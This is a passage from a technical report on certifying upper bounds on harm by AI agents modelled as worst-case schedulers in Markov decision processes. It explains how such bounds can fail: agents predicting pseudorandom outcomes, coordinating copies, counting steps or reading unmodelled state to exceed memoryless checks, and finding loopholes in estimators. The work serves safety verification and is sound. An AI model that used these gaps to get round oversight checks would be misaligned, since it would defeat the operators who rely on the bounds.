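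One step of the model has to match a known amount of real activity. If the operator wants a bound for one hour and assumes the agent takes one action in that time, the bound is 0.4. If the agent actually takes four actions, the probability of harm can reach Pmax(4) = 0.925. Since Pmax(k) never falls as k grows, an upper limit on the number of actions is enough, and a rate limiter can enforce one. Surroundings that change on their own at random times are harder to handle, because somebody has to estimate how fast they change. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) bounds how much errors in these estimates can affect the probability of reaching a goal by time t. This bound approaches 1 as t grows, which is too pessimistic when only the speeds are wrong. In that case the real error shrinks back to zero, because the system ends up in the same places,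 a little sooner or later.

The bound assumes that the AI cannot foresee random outcomes. In an MDP, the agent chooses an action before the outcome is drawn. Suppose the agent could tell, before it acts, how each of its three actions would turn out, and that the three outcomes are independent. Over two steps, it would fail to cause harm only if *quick* and *idle* would be harmless both times and *stage* would not open a hole the first time. That has probability 0.594² × 0.5 ≈ 0.176, so the agent could cause harm with probability 0.824, which is above Pmax(2) = 0.7. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) calls schedulers of this kind prophetic. In one of its examples, a scheduler that can see when random timers will run out reaches the goal with probability 1, while one without this information reaches it with probability 1/2.

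This is a practical worry in simulated environments, where "chance" usually comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula whose outputs look random. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on linear congruential generators, which compute each number by multiplying the last one, adding a constant and taking a remainder. The transformers learned to predict sequences with multipliers and increments they had never seen, for moduli up to 2^32. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extended this to permuted generators, which scramble their output, and found that the number of earlier outputs needed grows roughly with the square root of the modulus. It left open whether transformers can approach cryptographically secure generators. An engineer who wants the premise to hold should use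 a cryptographically secure generator or hardware randomness, and draw the number only after the AI has committed to its action.

Knowing a hidden fact can have the same effect as foresight. If the 0.4 for *quick* is an average over good and faulty updates, an agent that has read the bug reports can use *quick* only on the faulty ones.

The model also has to include copies of the AI. If two copies on separate servers both take *quick*, the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the servers' random outcomes are independent, this probability can reach 1 − (1 − Pmax(k))^n for n copies on separate servers, and coordination cannot raise it further. A maximum of 0.001 per server becomes about 0.39 across 500 servers. Copies that share one server need a model of their joint actions, since one may run *stage* while another runs *quick*. In that model, all the copies together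 count as a single scheduler. If a tool contains its own language model, the MDP has to treat that model's choices as open as well.

Finally, the transition probabilities have to be right, or wrong only in ways that overstate the danger. If *quick* fails half the time, the maximum for one step is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The slack in a certificate's inequalities shows how much error in the probabilities it can tolerate. The bound 0.1 + 0.3 · k for the server allows an average danger level of up to 0.4 after *idle*, and in the model it is only 0.109. The bound would still hold if *idle* caused harm a third of the time instead of once in a hundred.

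### How much a wrong model adds

Suppose the engineer knows that the model is nearly right. For every state and action, the real system and the model can run side by side so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. Then for every AI policy,

real harm within k steps ≤ Pmax(k) + 1 − (1 − e)^k.

Suppose the same AI acts in both systems, starting from the same state. As long as the two runs agree, the AI has seen the same things in both and can make the same choice. The runs agree for all k steps with probability at least (1 − e)^k. If harm occurs in the real run, then either it also occurs in the model's run, which has probability at most Pmax(k), or the runs disagree somewhere, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − e)^k. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the policy is certain to be safe in the model, so it is safe in reality with probability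 at least (1 − e)^k.

The table shows what the error term adds to the bound.

| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

An error of one in ten thousand at each step adds nearly ten percentage points over 1,000 steps. Reducing that to a tenth of a point requires an error of one in a million. Even if an engineer could see every error, they would need about three million error-free trials of an action in a given state to be 95% confident that its error rate there is below one in a million.

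The limit e also has to hold for every state and action, not just on average, because the AI chooses which actions to take. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models of the environment, warns that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The scheduler with the highest real harm would choose those actions.

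Nobody can improve the formula for the error term without further assumptions. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves that it is tight for Markov chains, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the difference between two chains is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^k. The second paper also gives a bound that helps when runs tend to end early. If N is the number of steps until the process reaches the target or a state from which the target is unreachable, the error changes the probability of ever reaching the target by at most e times the average of N.

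The same argument works for each scheduler in an MDP. On the server, the scheduler that always idles keeps the process going longest, for 100 steps on average. An error of 0.0001 per step therefore adds at most 0.01, however long the horizon, provided that nothing can go wrong after Done. For an agent that finishes its task in a few dozen steps and then stops, this is a much tighter bound than the general formula gives.

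### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Often an engineer can give a range for a probability more honestly than a single number. An interval MDP has a lower and an upper limit for each transition, and it stands for every MDP whose probabilities lie within those limits. To bound harm, backward induction then takes the maximum over the probabilities as well as the actions:

V_n(s) = max over a, max over P within the limits for (s, a), of Σ_s′ P(s′) · V_{n−1}(s′).

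In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe a simple algorithm for finding the worst-case probabilities. It sorts the possible next states by value and gives each one its lower limit. These limits usually sum to less than one, so it then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state first, up to that state's upper limit, and continues down the order until none is left.

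Suppose that on the server, *idle* causes harm with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02, and *quick* with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. *Stage* opens a hole with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. With one step left in Normal, the worst action is *quick*, which causes harm with probability up to 0.5. With two steps left, *stage* leads to Exposed, with value 1, or Normal, with value 0.5. Each state first gets its minimum probability of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to Exposed because its value is higher. The worst-case probability of harm is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

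| k | Pmax(k) with exact probabilities | Maximum over the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.968 |

In most of this literature, the agent wants a high reward, and in the worst case a second player, called nature or the adversary, picks the probabilities against it. Suilen and colleagues call the case in which both players have the same goal "optimistic". The term can mislead, because a safety claim needs this case when the target is harm. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which presents a software package of that name, lets the user choose maximization or minimization separately for the agent and the adversary. A harm bound needs maximization for both. PRISM and Storm can also solve interval MDPs, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), which uses interval MDPs as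 finite-state models of continuous systems.

Interval MDPs fit Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a world model, which is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) that assigns to each state and action a set of possible distributions over the AI's next observation and the next state. Such a set is called a credal set, and an ordinary MDP is the special case in which every set has one member. An interval MDP describes each set with ranges of probabilities. To represent an error of at most e per step, each set can instead include every distribution within a certain distance of a best estimate.

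Ranges don't capture links between probabilities. If *quick* and *stage* are risky for the same reason, and only one of them can be at its upper limit, the calculation still sets both to their upper limits, so the bound is valid but higher than it needs to be. For linked probabilities in general, Suilen and colleagues report that even evaluating one policy in the worst case is NP-hard for discounted rewards, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. A harm bound is still easy to compute if the engineer has a short list of complete candidate models, because the worst case is the largest of their Pmax(k) values.

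The ranges can come from data. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count how often each action leads to each next state and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The server has six uncertain transitions. To give 95% confidence that all six ranges contain the true probabilities, each range extends √(ln 240 / (2n)) either side of the observed frequency, where n is the number of trials of each action. After 1,000 trials that is about 0.052. If the observed frequencies equal the model's probabilities, the bound for two steps is about 0.755, compared with 0.7 for the exact model. For *idle*, though, the range runs from almost zero to 0.062, about six times the true risk. Making the ranges ten times narrower takes a hundred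 times as many trials.

This need for data was evident in experiments that used the ranges to decide which actions a learning agent could take in environments with 202 to 2,000 states. The ranges with a statistical guarantee were sometimes too wide to show that any action was safe enough. Another method produced more usable ranges, but without the guarantee.

The method also assumes that the engineer already knows which next states are possible. Suppose *quick* opens a hole once in 2,000 times, but the model has no such transition. The range for that outcome is then zero, and there is about a 61% chance that 1,000 trials won't reveal the hole.

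### When nobody knows which model is right

Bengio and colleagues start from a list of candidate theories about the world, one of which is true, but nobody knows which. They compare this to a committee on which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote can go wrong because that member may be in the minority. The highest harm probability that any member predicts is always a valid bound, but on a large committee somebody will predict harm from almost everything. So Bengio and colleagues discard theories that the data have made implausible, and their mathematics is about how to do this without discarding the true one.

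Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is updated on the data to give a posterior probability. Bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior for a while, but with probability at least 1 − d, it never drops below d times its prior, however long the data keep coming. This is because one divided by this posterior is a supermartingale, so its expected value never rises, and it is unlikely ever to reach many times its starting value.

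The resulting rule ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Since the combined posterior is at most 1, any theory with a posterior of at least α is kept. If α is smaller than d times the true theory's prior, the true theory is kept at all times with probability at least 1 − d, and the highest harm probability among the kept theories is then a valid bound.

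A simpler result holds when the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the bound needs only one theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. But the result gives no limit on how much data this takes, and it does not cover an agent that changes its behavior as it learns, because such an agent does not produce independent samples.

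Bengio and colleagues use these bounds to accept or reject one proposed action at a time. The argument also works for the all-scheduler bound if every theory is an MDP. The bound is then the largest Pmax(k) among the theories on the list. It holds even if an unexamined AI chose which actions to try during data collection. As long as the AI has no information about the true theory beyond the data, its choices are equally likely under every theory and cancel out when the theories are compared. If it never tried *quick*, the theories in which *quick* is dangerous stay on the list, and the bound stays high.

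The guarantee requires caution. In the experiment, an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 steps. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined the average payoffs, and any payoff above a threshold made the machine explode. There are 1,024 such strings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α near one, the safeguard rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true risk was 0.5. A risk of 0.1 per action accumulates to 0.93 over 25 steps, so a limit on each action can't replace a limit over the whole horizon.

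The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the original list with a prior above zero, which is a strong assumption for a setting as complicated as the open internet. Computing the posteriors exactly is also infeasible for large sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them, and they list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

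## How does a scheduler's memory change the result over a finite horizon?

Pmax(k) is the highest probability of harm over all schedulers, including those that remember the full history. Many papers and programs consider only memoryless schedulers, whose choices depend only on the current state. The maximum over memoryless schedulers equals the maximum over all schedulers when there is no time limit, but it can be lower than Pmax(k) when there is one. In that case, it does not bound the risk from an AI that can count its steps.

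### Classes of schedulers

Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*, classify schedulers by whether they remember the past and whether they randomise. A deterministic scheduler picks a single action at each decision, while a randomised one may choose from a distribution over actions. Problems with time limits also need step-counting schedulers, which fall between memoryless and history-dependent ones because they remember only how many steps have passed.

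| Scheduler | What its choice depends on | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless deterministic | the state | the same action on every visit to Normal |
| Memoryless randomised | the state and a coin toss | the same mixture of actions on every visit to Normal |
| Step-counting | the state and the number of steps left, perhaps with a coin toss | a separate action or mixture for each number of steps left |
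| History-dependent | everything so far, perhaps with a coin toss | may also depend on which actions it took earlier |

Each class contains the ones above it, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise as we move down the table.

The classes of schedulers differ enormously in size. In an MDP with 10 states, three actions in each and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 59,049 memoryless deterministic schedulers and about 10^95 deterministic step-counting ones. A history-dependent scheduler needs a separate choice for each of about 10^19 possible sequences of states. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) point out in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that the number of history-dependent schedulers grows doubly exponentially.

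### Without a time limit, memory is useless

If harm counts whenever it happens, an agent in a given state faces the same future no matter when or how it got there, so the same choice is the most harmful on every visit. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, state the theorem that in a finite MDP there are memoryless deterministic schedulers that attain the highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a target.

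The proof for the maximum has one trap. Let V(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching harm from s. Outside harm it satisfies the Bellman equation without a step index,

V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′).

An action is "best" if it attains this maximum. Picking any best action in each state does not always give a policy that maximizes the probability of harm. For example, V(Normal) is 1, because an agent that keeps staging eventually causes harm. If the server also had an action *wait* that changed nothing, *wait* would be a best action in Normal, because it leads back to a state with value 1. But an agent that always waits in Normal never causes harm, so its probability of harm is 0.

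In each state with a positive value, we pick a best action that can also move the process closer to harm. To see that one always exists, suppose that from some of these states, best actions alone can never lead to harm. Call these states stuck, and let m be the highest value among them. Best actions in stuck states lead only to stuck states or to states with value 0, since otherwise best actions could lead to harm. From a stuck state with value m, the possible next states after a best action have values that average m. None is above m, so all equal m. The process then stays among stuck states with value m until the agent takes an action that isn't best. Because there are finitely many actions, any such action leaves an average value below m by at least some fixed amount. Harm can't happen before then, so its probability from these states is below m, which contradicts the definition of m.

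If the scheduler always takes the chosen actions, the average value stays the same from step to step because those actions are best. They also bring the process closer to harm, so it cannot stay forever among states with values between 0 and 1. It ends up either in harm, with value 1, or among states from which harm is unreachable, with value 0. The probability of harm is therefore exactly V(s), which the scheduler achieves without memory.

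Forejt and colleagues avoid this problem in software by replacing a state's recorded action only when a new action gives a strictly higher probability.

The theorem requires a finite MDP. Suppose an agent at rung n of an infinite ladder can either climb or jump, and jumping causes harm with probability 1 − 1/n. Climbing one more rung before jumping always makes harm more likely, but an agent that climbs forever does no harm, so no scheduler attains the supremum of 1. Bertrand and colleagues report that memoryless deterministic schedulers can still get arbitrarily close to the supremum when the states are countable.

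### What a time limit changes

Over a finite horizon, the most harmful action in Normal depends on how many steps remain. It is *stage* when two remain and *quick* when one remains.

With k = 2, always idling causes harm with probability 0.0199, always taking *quick* with 0.4 and always staging with 0.5.

A memoryless scheduler can do slightly better by tossing a coin. Suppose it stages with probability z and takes *quick* with probability 1 − z on every visit. Harm within two steps can happen in three ways:

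- *quick* comes first and fails, with probability 0.4 · (1 − z)
- *stage* comes first and opens a hole, with probability 0.5 · z
- *stage* comes first and changes nothing, and then *quick* fails, with probability 0.5 · z · 0.4 · (1 − z)

These add up to 0.4 + 0.3z − 0.2z², which has a maximum of 0.5125 at z = 0.75. Mixing in some idling doesn't raise this maximum.

A step-counting scheduler stages first and takes *quick* on the last step. It causes harm with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.7, which is Pmax(2).

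| Scheduler for k = 2 | Probability of harm | At most 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Always *stage* | 0.5 | yes |
| *Stage* 75%, *quick* 25% | 0.5125 | yes |
| *Stage*, then *quick* | 0.7 | no |

An operator who tolerates a probability of 0.6 would accept this server after checking all memoryless schedulers but reject it after checking all schedulers. When nobody has examined the AI, the operator can safely rely only on the check of all schedulers.

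Memory also lowers the minimum probability of harm. Within two steps, the minimum for memoryless schedulers is 0.0199, which they reach by always idling. A scheduler that counts steps can lower it to 0.01 by idling on the first step and staging on the second.

An older example shows that memory can matter within just three steps. Jansen reprints it in *Model checking PCTL on MDPs*, a set of lecture slides, from a paper by Christel Baier and Marta Kwiatkowska. In the start state, the scheduler can take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 1/4, or a longer route that leads to an intermediate state with probability 1/2. From there, the process is equally likely to reach the target or return to the start. Within three steps, each of the two memoryless deterministic schedulers succeeds with probability exactly 1/4. A scheduler that takes the longer route first, then gambles if it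 returns to the start, succeeds with probability 5/16. The example's property is that the probability can exceed 1/4, so checking only the two memoryless deterministic schedulers would give the wrong answer.

### Why a step counter is enough

Knowing the number of steps left changes the maximum, but remembering more than that does not change it further, because for every scheduler there is a step-counting scheduler with exactly the same probability of causing harm within k steps.

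To prove this, treat harm as absorbing, which doesn't affect whether it happens in time. Given any scheduler σ, define a step-counting scheduler τ by

τ(s, n)(a) = the probability that σ takes action a, given that the process is in s with n steps left.

If the process never reaches s with n steps left under σ, τ can choose any action there. The process starts in the same state under σ and τ. Suppose that with n steps left, it is in each state with the same probability under both. Then by the definition of τ, each combination of state and action also has the same probability under both. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the two schedulers still give each state the same probability with n − 1 steps left. By induction, the process is in Harm at the end of the horizon with the same probability under σ and τ.

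This replacement may turn a deterministic scheduler into a randomised one, but we can remove the randomness. A run visits each combination of a state and a number of steps left at most once. So, as in the proof of backward induction, the probability of harm is an average over the actions τ might take at that combination, and always taking the most harmful one cannot lower it. Doing this for every combination gives a deterministic step-counting scheduler that is at least as harmful as σ. There are finitely many such schedulers, so one of them attains Pmax(k).

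The argument also explains why randomizing helps memoryless schedulers. A memoryless scheduler uses the same mixture on every visit, so the mixture's probabilities multiply, giving a curve such as 0.4 + 0.3z − 0.2z² that can peak between its endpoints. Randomizing lets the scheduler stage first and take *quick* second some of the time, while the worst scheduler uses a clock to do so every time.

Backward induction also finds the worst scheduler. In each round, the program records which action had the highest value in each state, and the scheduler looks up the entry for its current state and the number of steps left. On the server, the entry for Normal is *quick* with one step left and *stage* with two or more. Recording the scheduler takes more memory than computing only the bound, because the program has to keep the entries from every round rather than just the last two lists of values.

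### Putting the clock into the state

A step-counting scheduler needs memory only because the state doesn't include the number of steps left. If we add that number to the state, a memoryless scheduler can make the same choices.

The same construction turned each state s into pairs (s, n) for the certificates. In PRISM, the construction needs one extra module that runs in step with the server.

```
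const int k;

module clock
  n : [0..k] init k;   // steps left

  [idle]  n>0 -> (n'=n-1);
  [quick] n>0 -> (n'=n-1);
  [stage] n>0 -> (n'=n-1);
  [fail]  n>0 -> (n'=n-1);
  [stay]  n>0 -> (n'=n-1);
  [end]   n=0 -> true;
endmodule
```

PRISM modules that share an action name must take that action together, so each move of the server lowers n by one. When n reaches 0, only *end* is possible and the server stops changing. The query `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]`, which has no time limit, now returns 0.7 for k = 2.

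The worst scheduler in this model takes *stage* in (Normal, 2) and *quick* in (Normal, 1). These are different states, so the scheduler is memoryless and deterministic. By the theorem for unbounded harm, every finite MDP has such a worst scheduler, which gives a second proof that a step counter is enough memory. Forejt and colleagues use the construction to reduce rewards over a fixed number of steps to rewards that accumulate until the process reaches a target.

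A method that handles only memoryless schedulers becomes valid for a time limit once the model includes the clock. The same applies to an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to look for the worst behavior. A neural network whose only input is the server's state is a memoryless scheduler, so it cannot exceed a probability of 0.5125 within two steps. It can reach 0.7 if the number of steps left is also an input.

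### How fast the difference disappears

| k | Best memoryless deterministic | Best memoryless randomised | Pmax(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 0.9980 | 0.9980 | 0.9988 |

From k = 3 on, always staging is the most harmful memoryless scheduler and a coin no longer helps. It causes harm with probability 1 − 0.5^(k−1), so the difference from Pmax(k) is 0.4 · 0.5^(k−1), which halves with every extra step. (In relative terms the mistake doesn't shrink. The lowest chance of staying safe is only 60% of what always staging suggests, however long the horizon.)

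In any finite MDP, the difference between Pmax(k) and the best memoryless scheduler's probability of causing harm within k steps tends to zero as k grows. Some memoryless scheduler attains the highest probability of ever causing harm, and its probability of causing harm within k steps rises towards that maximum. Pmax(k) always lies between these two probabilities, so it converges to the same maximum.

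The two probabilities can take a long time to meet, though, and the difference can grow first. On the server without *stage*, the worst scheduler idles until the last step and then takes *quick*, which causes harm within 50 steps with probability 0.633. Always idling gives 0.395 and always taking *quick* gives 0.4. The most harmful fixed mixture takes *quick* about 4% of the time and gives 0.476. At 100 steps, the most harmful memoryless scheduler always idles, which gives 0.634 against a true maximum of 0.778. The difference doesn't fall below 0.01 until 366 steps. An operator planning for an hour or a day could easily be in the range where a scheduler that counts steps is noticeably more likely to cause harm than any memoryless one.

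### How much memory the worst scheduler needs

The proof above allows a counter that runs from k down to 1, which takes about log₂ k bits. In *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012) asked whether a smaller counter is enough if the scheduler only has to come within ε of the maximum. They study MDPs whose randomness comes from fair coin tosses, and schedulers whose memory is some kind of counter. They measure memory in bits, as the logarithm of the number of values the counter can take.

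A counter with log₂ log₂(1/ε) + n + 1 bits is provably enough for an MDP with n states, whatever the horizon. With 20 states and ε = 0.01, the counter needs 24 bits.

The proof treats short and long horizons separately. Beyond 2 · 2^n · log₂(1/ε) steps, a memoryless scheduler that is optimal without a time limit comes within ε of the maximum, so it needs no counter. For a shorter horizon, the scheduler counts every step, and taking the logarithm of the largest such horizon gives the formula above. With 20 states and ε = 0.01, the cutoff is about 14 million steps. For the server, always staging comes within 0.01 of the maximum much sooner, from k = 7.

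Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen also show that the formula can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In their simplest example, only one state offers a choice. A sure route to the target takes three steps, and a shortcut takes two but works only half the time, so the scheduler should take the shortcut only if exactly two steps remain. The process reaches this state only after a repeated coin flip comes up the right way, so its arrival time is unpredictable. It rarely arrives with exactly two steps left, but for a suitable horizon, choosing wrongly then lowers the probability of reaching the target by more than ε. To recognise that case, the scheduler has to distinguish about log₂(1/ε) different times.

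A second family of examples explains the n in the formula. Here the slow route requires i tails in a row from a fair coin, and every failure returns to the beginning. This route is better than a fifty-fifty shortcut only when the number of steps left reaches a threshold, which is at least 2^(i−2). The scheduler's choice depends on whether that many steps remain, so its counter must be able to reach a number exponential in the number of states.

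An exactly optimal scheduler can need far more memory. In another construction, the best action at one state depends on whether the number of steps left has a certain remainder when divided by a prime. Combining one such piece for each of the first few primes gives a pattern of best actions that repeats only after a number of steps equal to the product of those primes. With the first ten primes, the MDP has 258 states and the pattern repeats every 6,469,693,230 steps. In general, the period can grow like 2 to the power of √(n log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, and Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen conjectured that a period of 2^n is always enough. A nearly optimal scheduler can ignore the pattern because both actions lead to the target almost surely, so the choice between them matters very little over long horizons.

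For a safety claim, this means that even an unsophisticated agent can produce near-worst behavior if it has a small counter, which an agent that rereads its own transcript already has.

### When harm depends on the past

The proof that a step counter is enough assumes that we can tell from the current state whether harm has occurred. Some requirements are about the order or combination of events, and the current state may not hold enough information to check them.

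*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) gives an example that D'Argenio and colleagues reuse. A system has an ordinary state and an alarm state. In the ordinary state, one action tends to keep the system there and the other tends to set off the alarm. The property holds if the alarm is on after one step and then stays off for a given number of steps. To maximize the probability of this, a scheduler should first choose the action that tends to set off the alarm and later choose the other action, although it makes both choices in the same state.

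Suppose the two actions keep the system in the ordinary state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the alarm always switches off after one step, and success requires two quiet steps. A scheduler that changes actions succeeds with probability 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. The two memoryless deterministic schedulers succeed with probabilities 0.09 and 0.16, and the best fixed mixture of the actions succeeds with probability 0.25.

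Both papers use the example to separate memoryless from history-dependent schedulers, but a step counter would be enough here, because the property distinguishes the steps. A counter can fail in other cases. Suppose a request comes from a customer or an employee, with equal probability, and the agent then reaches a single state in which it sends either the payroll or the customer files. It does harm if it sends the payroll to a customer or the customer files to an employee. The state and the number of steps left are the same whoever asked, so every step-counting scheduler sends the wrong file half the time. A scheduler that remembers who asked can send the wrong file every time, so the true maximum probability of harm is 1.

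As with the clock, the remedy is to put the missing fact into the state. Once the state records who asked, harm is an ordinary label, and backward induction gives the right answer. Model checkers automate this for properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing whole runs. They translate the property into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and tracks what matters for the property. Kwiatkowska (2014) says in her tutorial slides, *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, that the scheduler then needs one memory mode for each state of the automaton.

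In MDPs with infinitely many states, a scheduler may need to remember more than the number of steps taken. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* studies the goal of visiting a given set of states infinitely often. It constructs an MDP in which no step-counting scheduler comes near the best probability of achieving this goal, and proves that a step counter plus one extra bit of memory is always enough to get arbitrarily close.

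Kwiatkowska notes that coin tosses can also matter when there are several requirements at once. Suppose we maximize the probability of harm on the server within two steps among schedulers that reach Done with probability at least 0.45. The most harmful deterministic scheduler that qualifies idles and then takes *quick*, causing harm with probability 0.406. Taking *stage* and then *quick* is more harmful but reaches Done with probability only 0.3. A scheduler that tosses a coin at the start to choose between these two plans can cause harm with probability 0.55.

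### "Memoryless schedulers suffice"

Tutorials often state as a general fact about model checking MDPs that memoryless strategies suffice. In her slides, Kwiatkowska calls this a "crucial result" for PCTL on MDPs and makes no exception for time limits, though she defined PCTL with its step-bounded operator three slides earlier. More than 40 slides later, she says that step-bounded reachability needs strategies with finite memory. Her example is a robot on a grid whose highest probability of reaching a goal within three steps is 0.99. To achieve it, the robot has to go east from one square if it gets there after one step, and west if it gets there after two.

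Anyone who stops at the earlier slide might write a program that searches only over memoryless schedulers, which are rules from states to actions. According to Legay and colleagues, earlier methods that estimated maximum probabilities by simulation had the same restriction, partly because a full history-dependent scheduler is too large to store. Legay and colleagues instead give each scheduler a number. At every step, the program combines this number with the history so far and uses the result to seed a pseudorandom generator that picks the action. The same number and history always lead to the same choice, so the program can run one scheduler many times without storing a table of its choices. Sampling schedulers this way can find one that breaks a safety limit, but it can't show that no scheduler does.

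The two-step server is a quick test for any tool meant to compute Pmax(k). If the result is 0.7, the tool's search includes schedulers with a clock. If it is 0.5 or 0.5125, the tool has searched only memoryless schedulers, and its results for other models may also be too low.

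## Which schedulers could a real AI policy be, and can the others be ruled out?

Pmax(k) covers every scheduler, including many that no real agent could follow. For example, a scheduler can choose actions based on the full state of the model, so it can enter a password that the AI has no way of learning. Excluding such schedulers can lower the bound a great deal. But the operator might also exclude the AI's own policy, and then the lower number would not be a guaranteed bound on that policy's probability of causing harm.

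### Memory

*My Brain is Full* (2013) distinguishes policies that can use the last few states, policies that can use the elapsed time, and policies that can use a fixed amount of scratch memory. A language-model agent can usually use all three, through its context window, timestamps in tool output and a file of notes.

The worst scheduler needs only enough memory to count steps. Two bytes can count to 65,535, so limiting the size of the agent's notes file achieves nothing in practice. Cutting the context window to the last ten steps doesn't remove the counter either, because the agent can write "step 41" in one message and "step 42" in the next.

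Suppose the operator goes further and wipes everything after each step, so that the language model gets only a fresh description of the server. The AI is memoryless with respect to its input, but it can still look history-dependent in the MDP if the MDP merges states that the AI can tell apart.

On the example server, say that *stage* leaves a log file behind when it doesn't open a hole. The file has no effect on any of the risks, so the engineer left it out of the model. Apart from Harm and Done, the real server has three states:

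| Real state | State in the model | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| no log file | Normal | *stage* |
| log file | Normal | *quick* |
| open hole | Exposed | nothing to choose |

This agent needs no memory, because it only has to check whether the file exists. It causes harm within two steps with probability 0.7. In the model, though, it takes *stage* on its first visit to Normal and *quick* on its second, so it is not a memoryless scheduler there. The most harmful memoryless scheduler reaches only 0.5125. An operator who checked only memoryless schedulers because the AI has no memory would get a bound that the AI exceeds.

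The all-scheduler bound of 0.7 still holds, because a history-dependent scheduler can use the path to determine whether it has staged before. Restricting the check to memoryless schedulers is safe only if the AI has no memory and the model's state determines everything the AI sees. Few practical models meet the second condition. For example, Baheri and Wei reduce an agent's whole transcript to a handful of yes-or-no facts.

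If an agent has only a small, fixed amount of memory, the engineer can include that memory in the state, as with the clock. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) does this by pairing each state with each of K possible memory contents. Even ten bits of memory require 1,024 copies of every state.

### The smaller class can be harder to search

Backward induction is fast because it picks the worst action separately for each state and each number of steps left. A memoryless scheduler has to take the same action every time it visits a state. An action that makes harm more likely early in the run may make it less likely later, so the program can't choose each state's action separately.

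*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some memoryless deterministic policy has exactly a given value over a finite horizon. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and they have no known fast method. The proof turns a graph into an MDP by making each vertex a state and each edge an action. The reward at each vertex is a different power of a large number, so the total reward after as many steps as there are vertices shows how often the agent visited each one. One particular total means that the agent visited every vertex exactly once. Such a route is called a Hamiltonian path, and deciding whether a graph has one is a classic NP-complete problem.

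A harm bound needs the maximum rather than an exact value, so this theorem doesn't settle the matter. But other restricted searches are also hard. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost below a limit. Deciding whether a memoryless deterministic policy can do this is NP-complete.

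Allowing more memory sometimes makes the problem easier. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay below a limit after every history that can occur. In their example, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ and then moves to s₃, where one action earns a reward at a cost. The limit allows this cost after s₂ but not after s₁. A memoryless policy can therefore never collect the reward, while a policy that remembers where it started can collect it half the time. In general, finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find nearly optimal history-dependent policies if it may exceed the cost limits very slightly.

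An operator with a memoryless AI doesn't have to solve any of these problems, because Pmax(k) is also a valid bound for memoryless schedulers. Over long horizons, it is often close to the maximum over those schedulers.

### Information

Restricting what the scheduler can see may lower the bound far more. Suppose a command that wipes the server requires a random 10-bit code. The agent has three guesses, and a correct one causes harm. Whether a guess is correct depends on the code, so the MDP's state must include the code. The first step draws it at random, before the agent guesses.

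| Scheduler | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| sees the code | 1 |
| doesn't see it, but remembers its guesses | 3/1024 ≈ 0.00293 |
| doesn't see it, and always repeats the same guess | 1/1024 ≈ 0.00098 |

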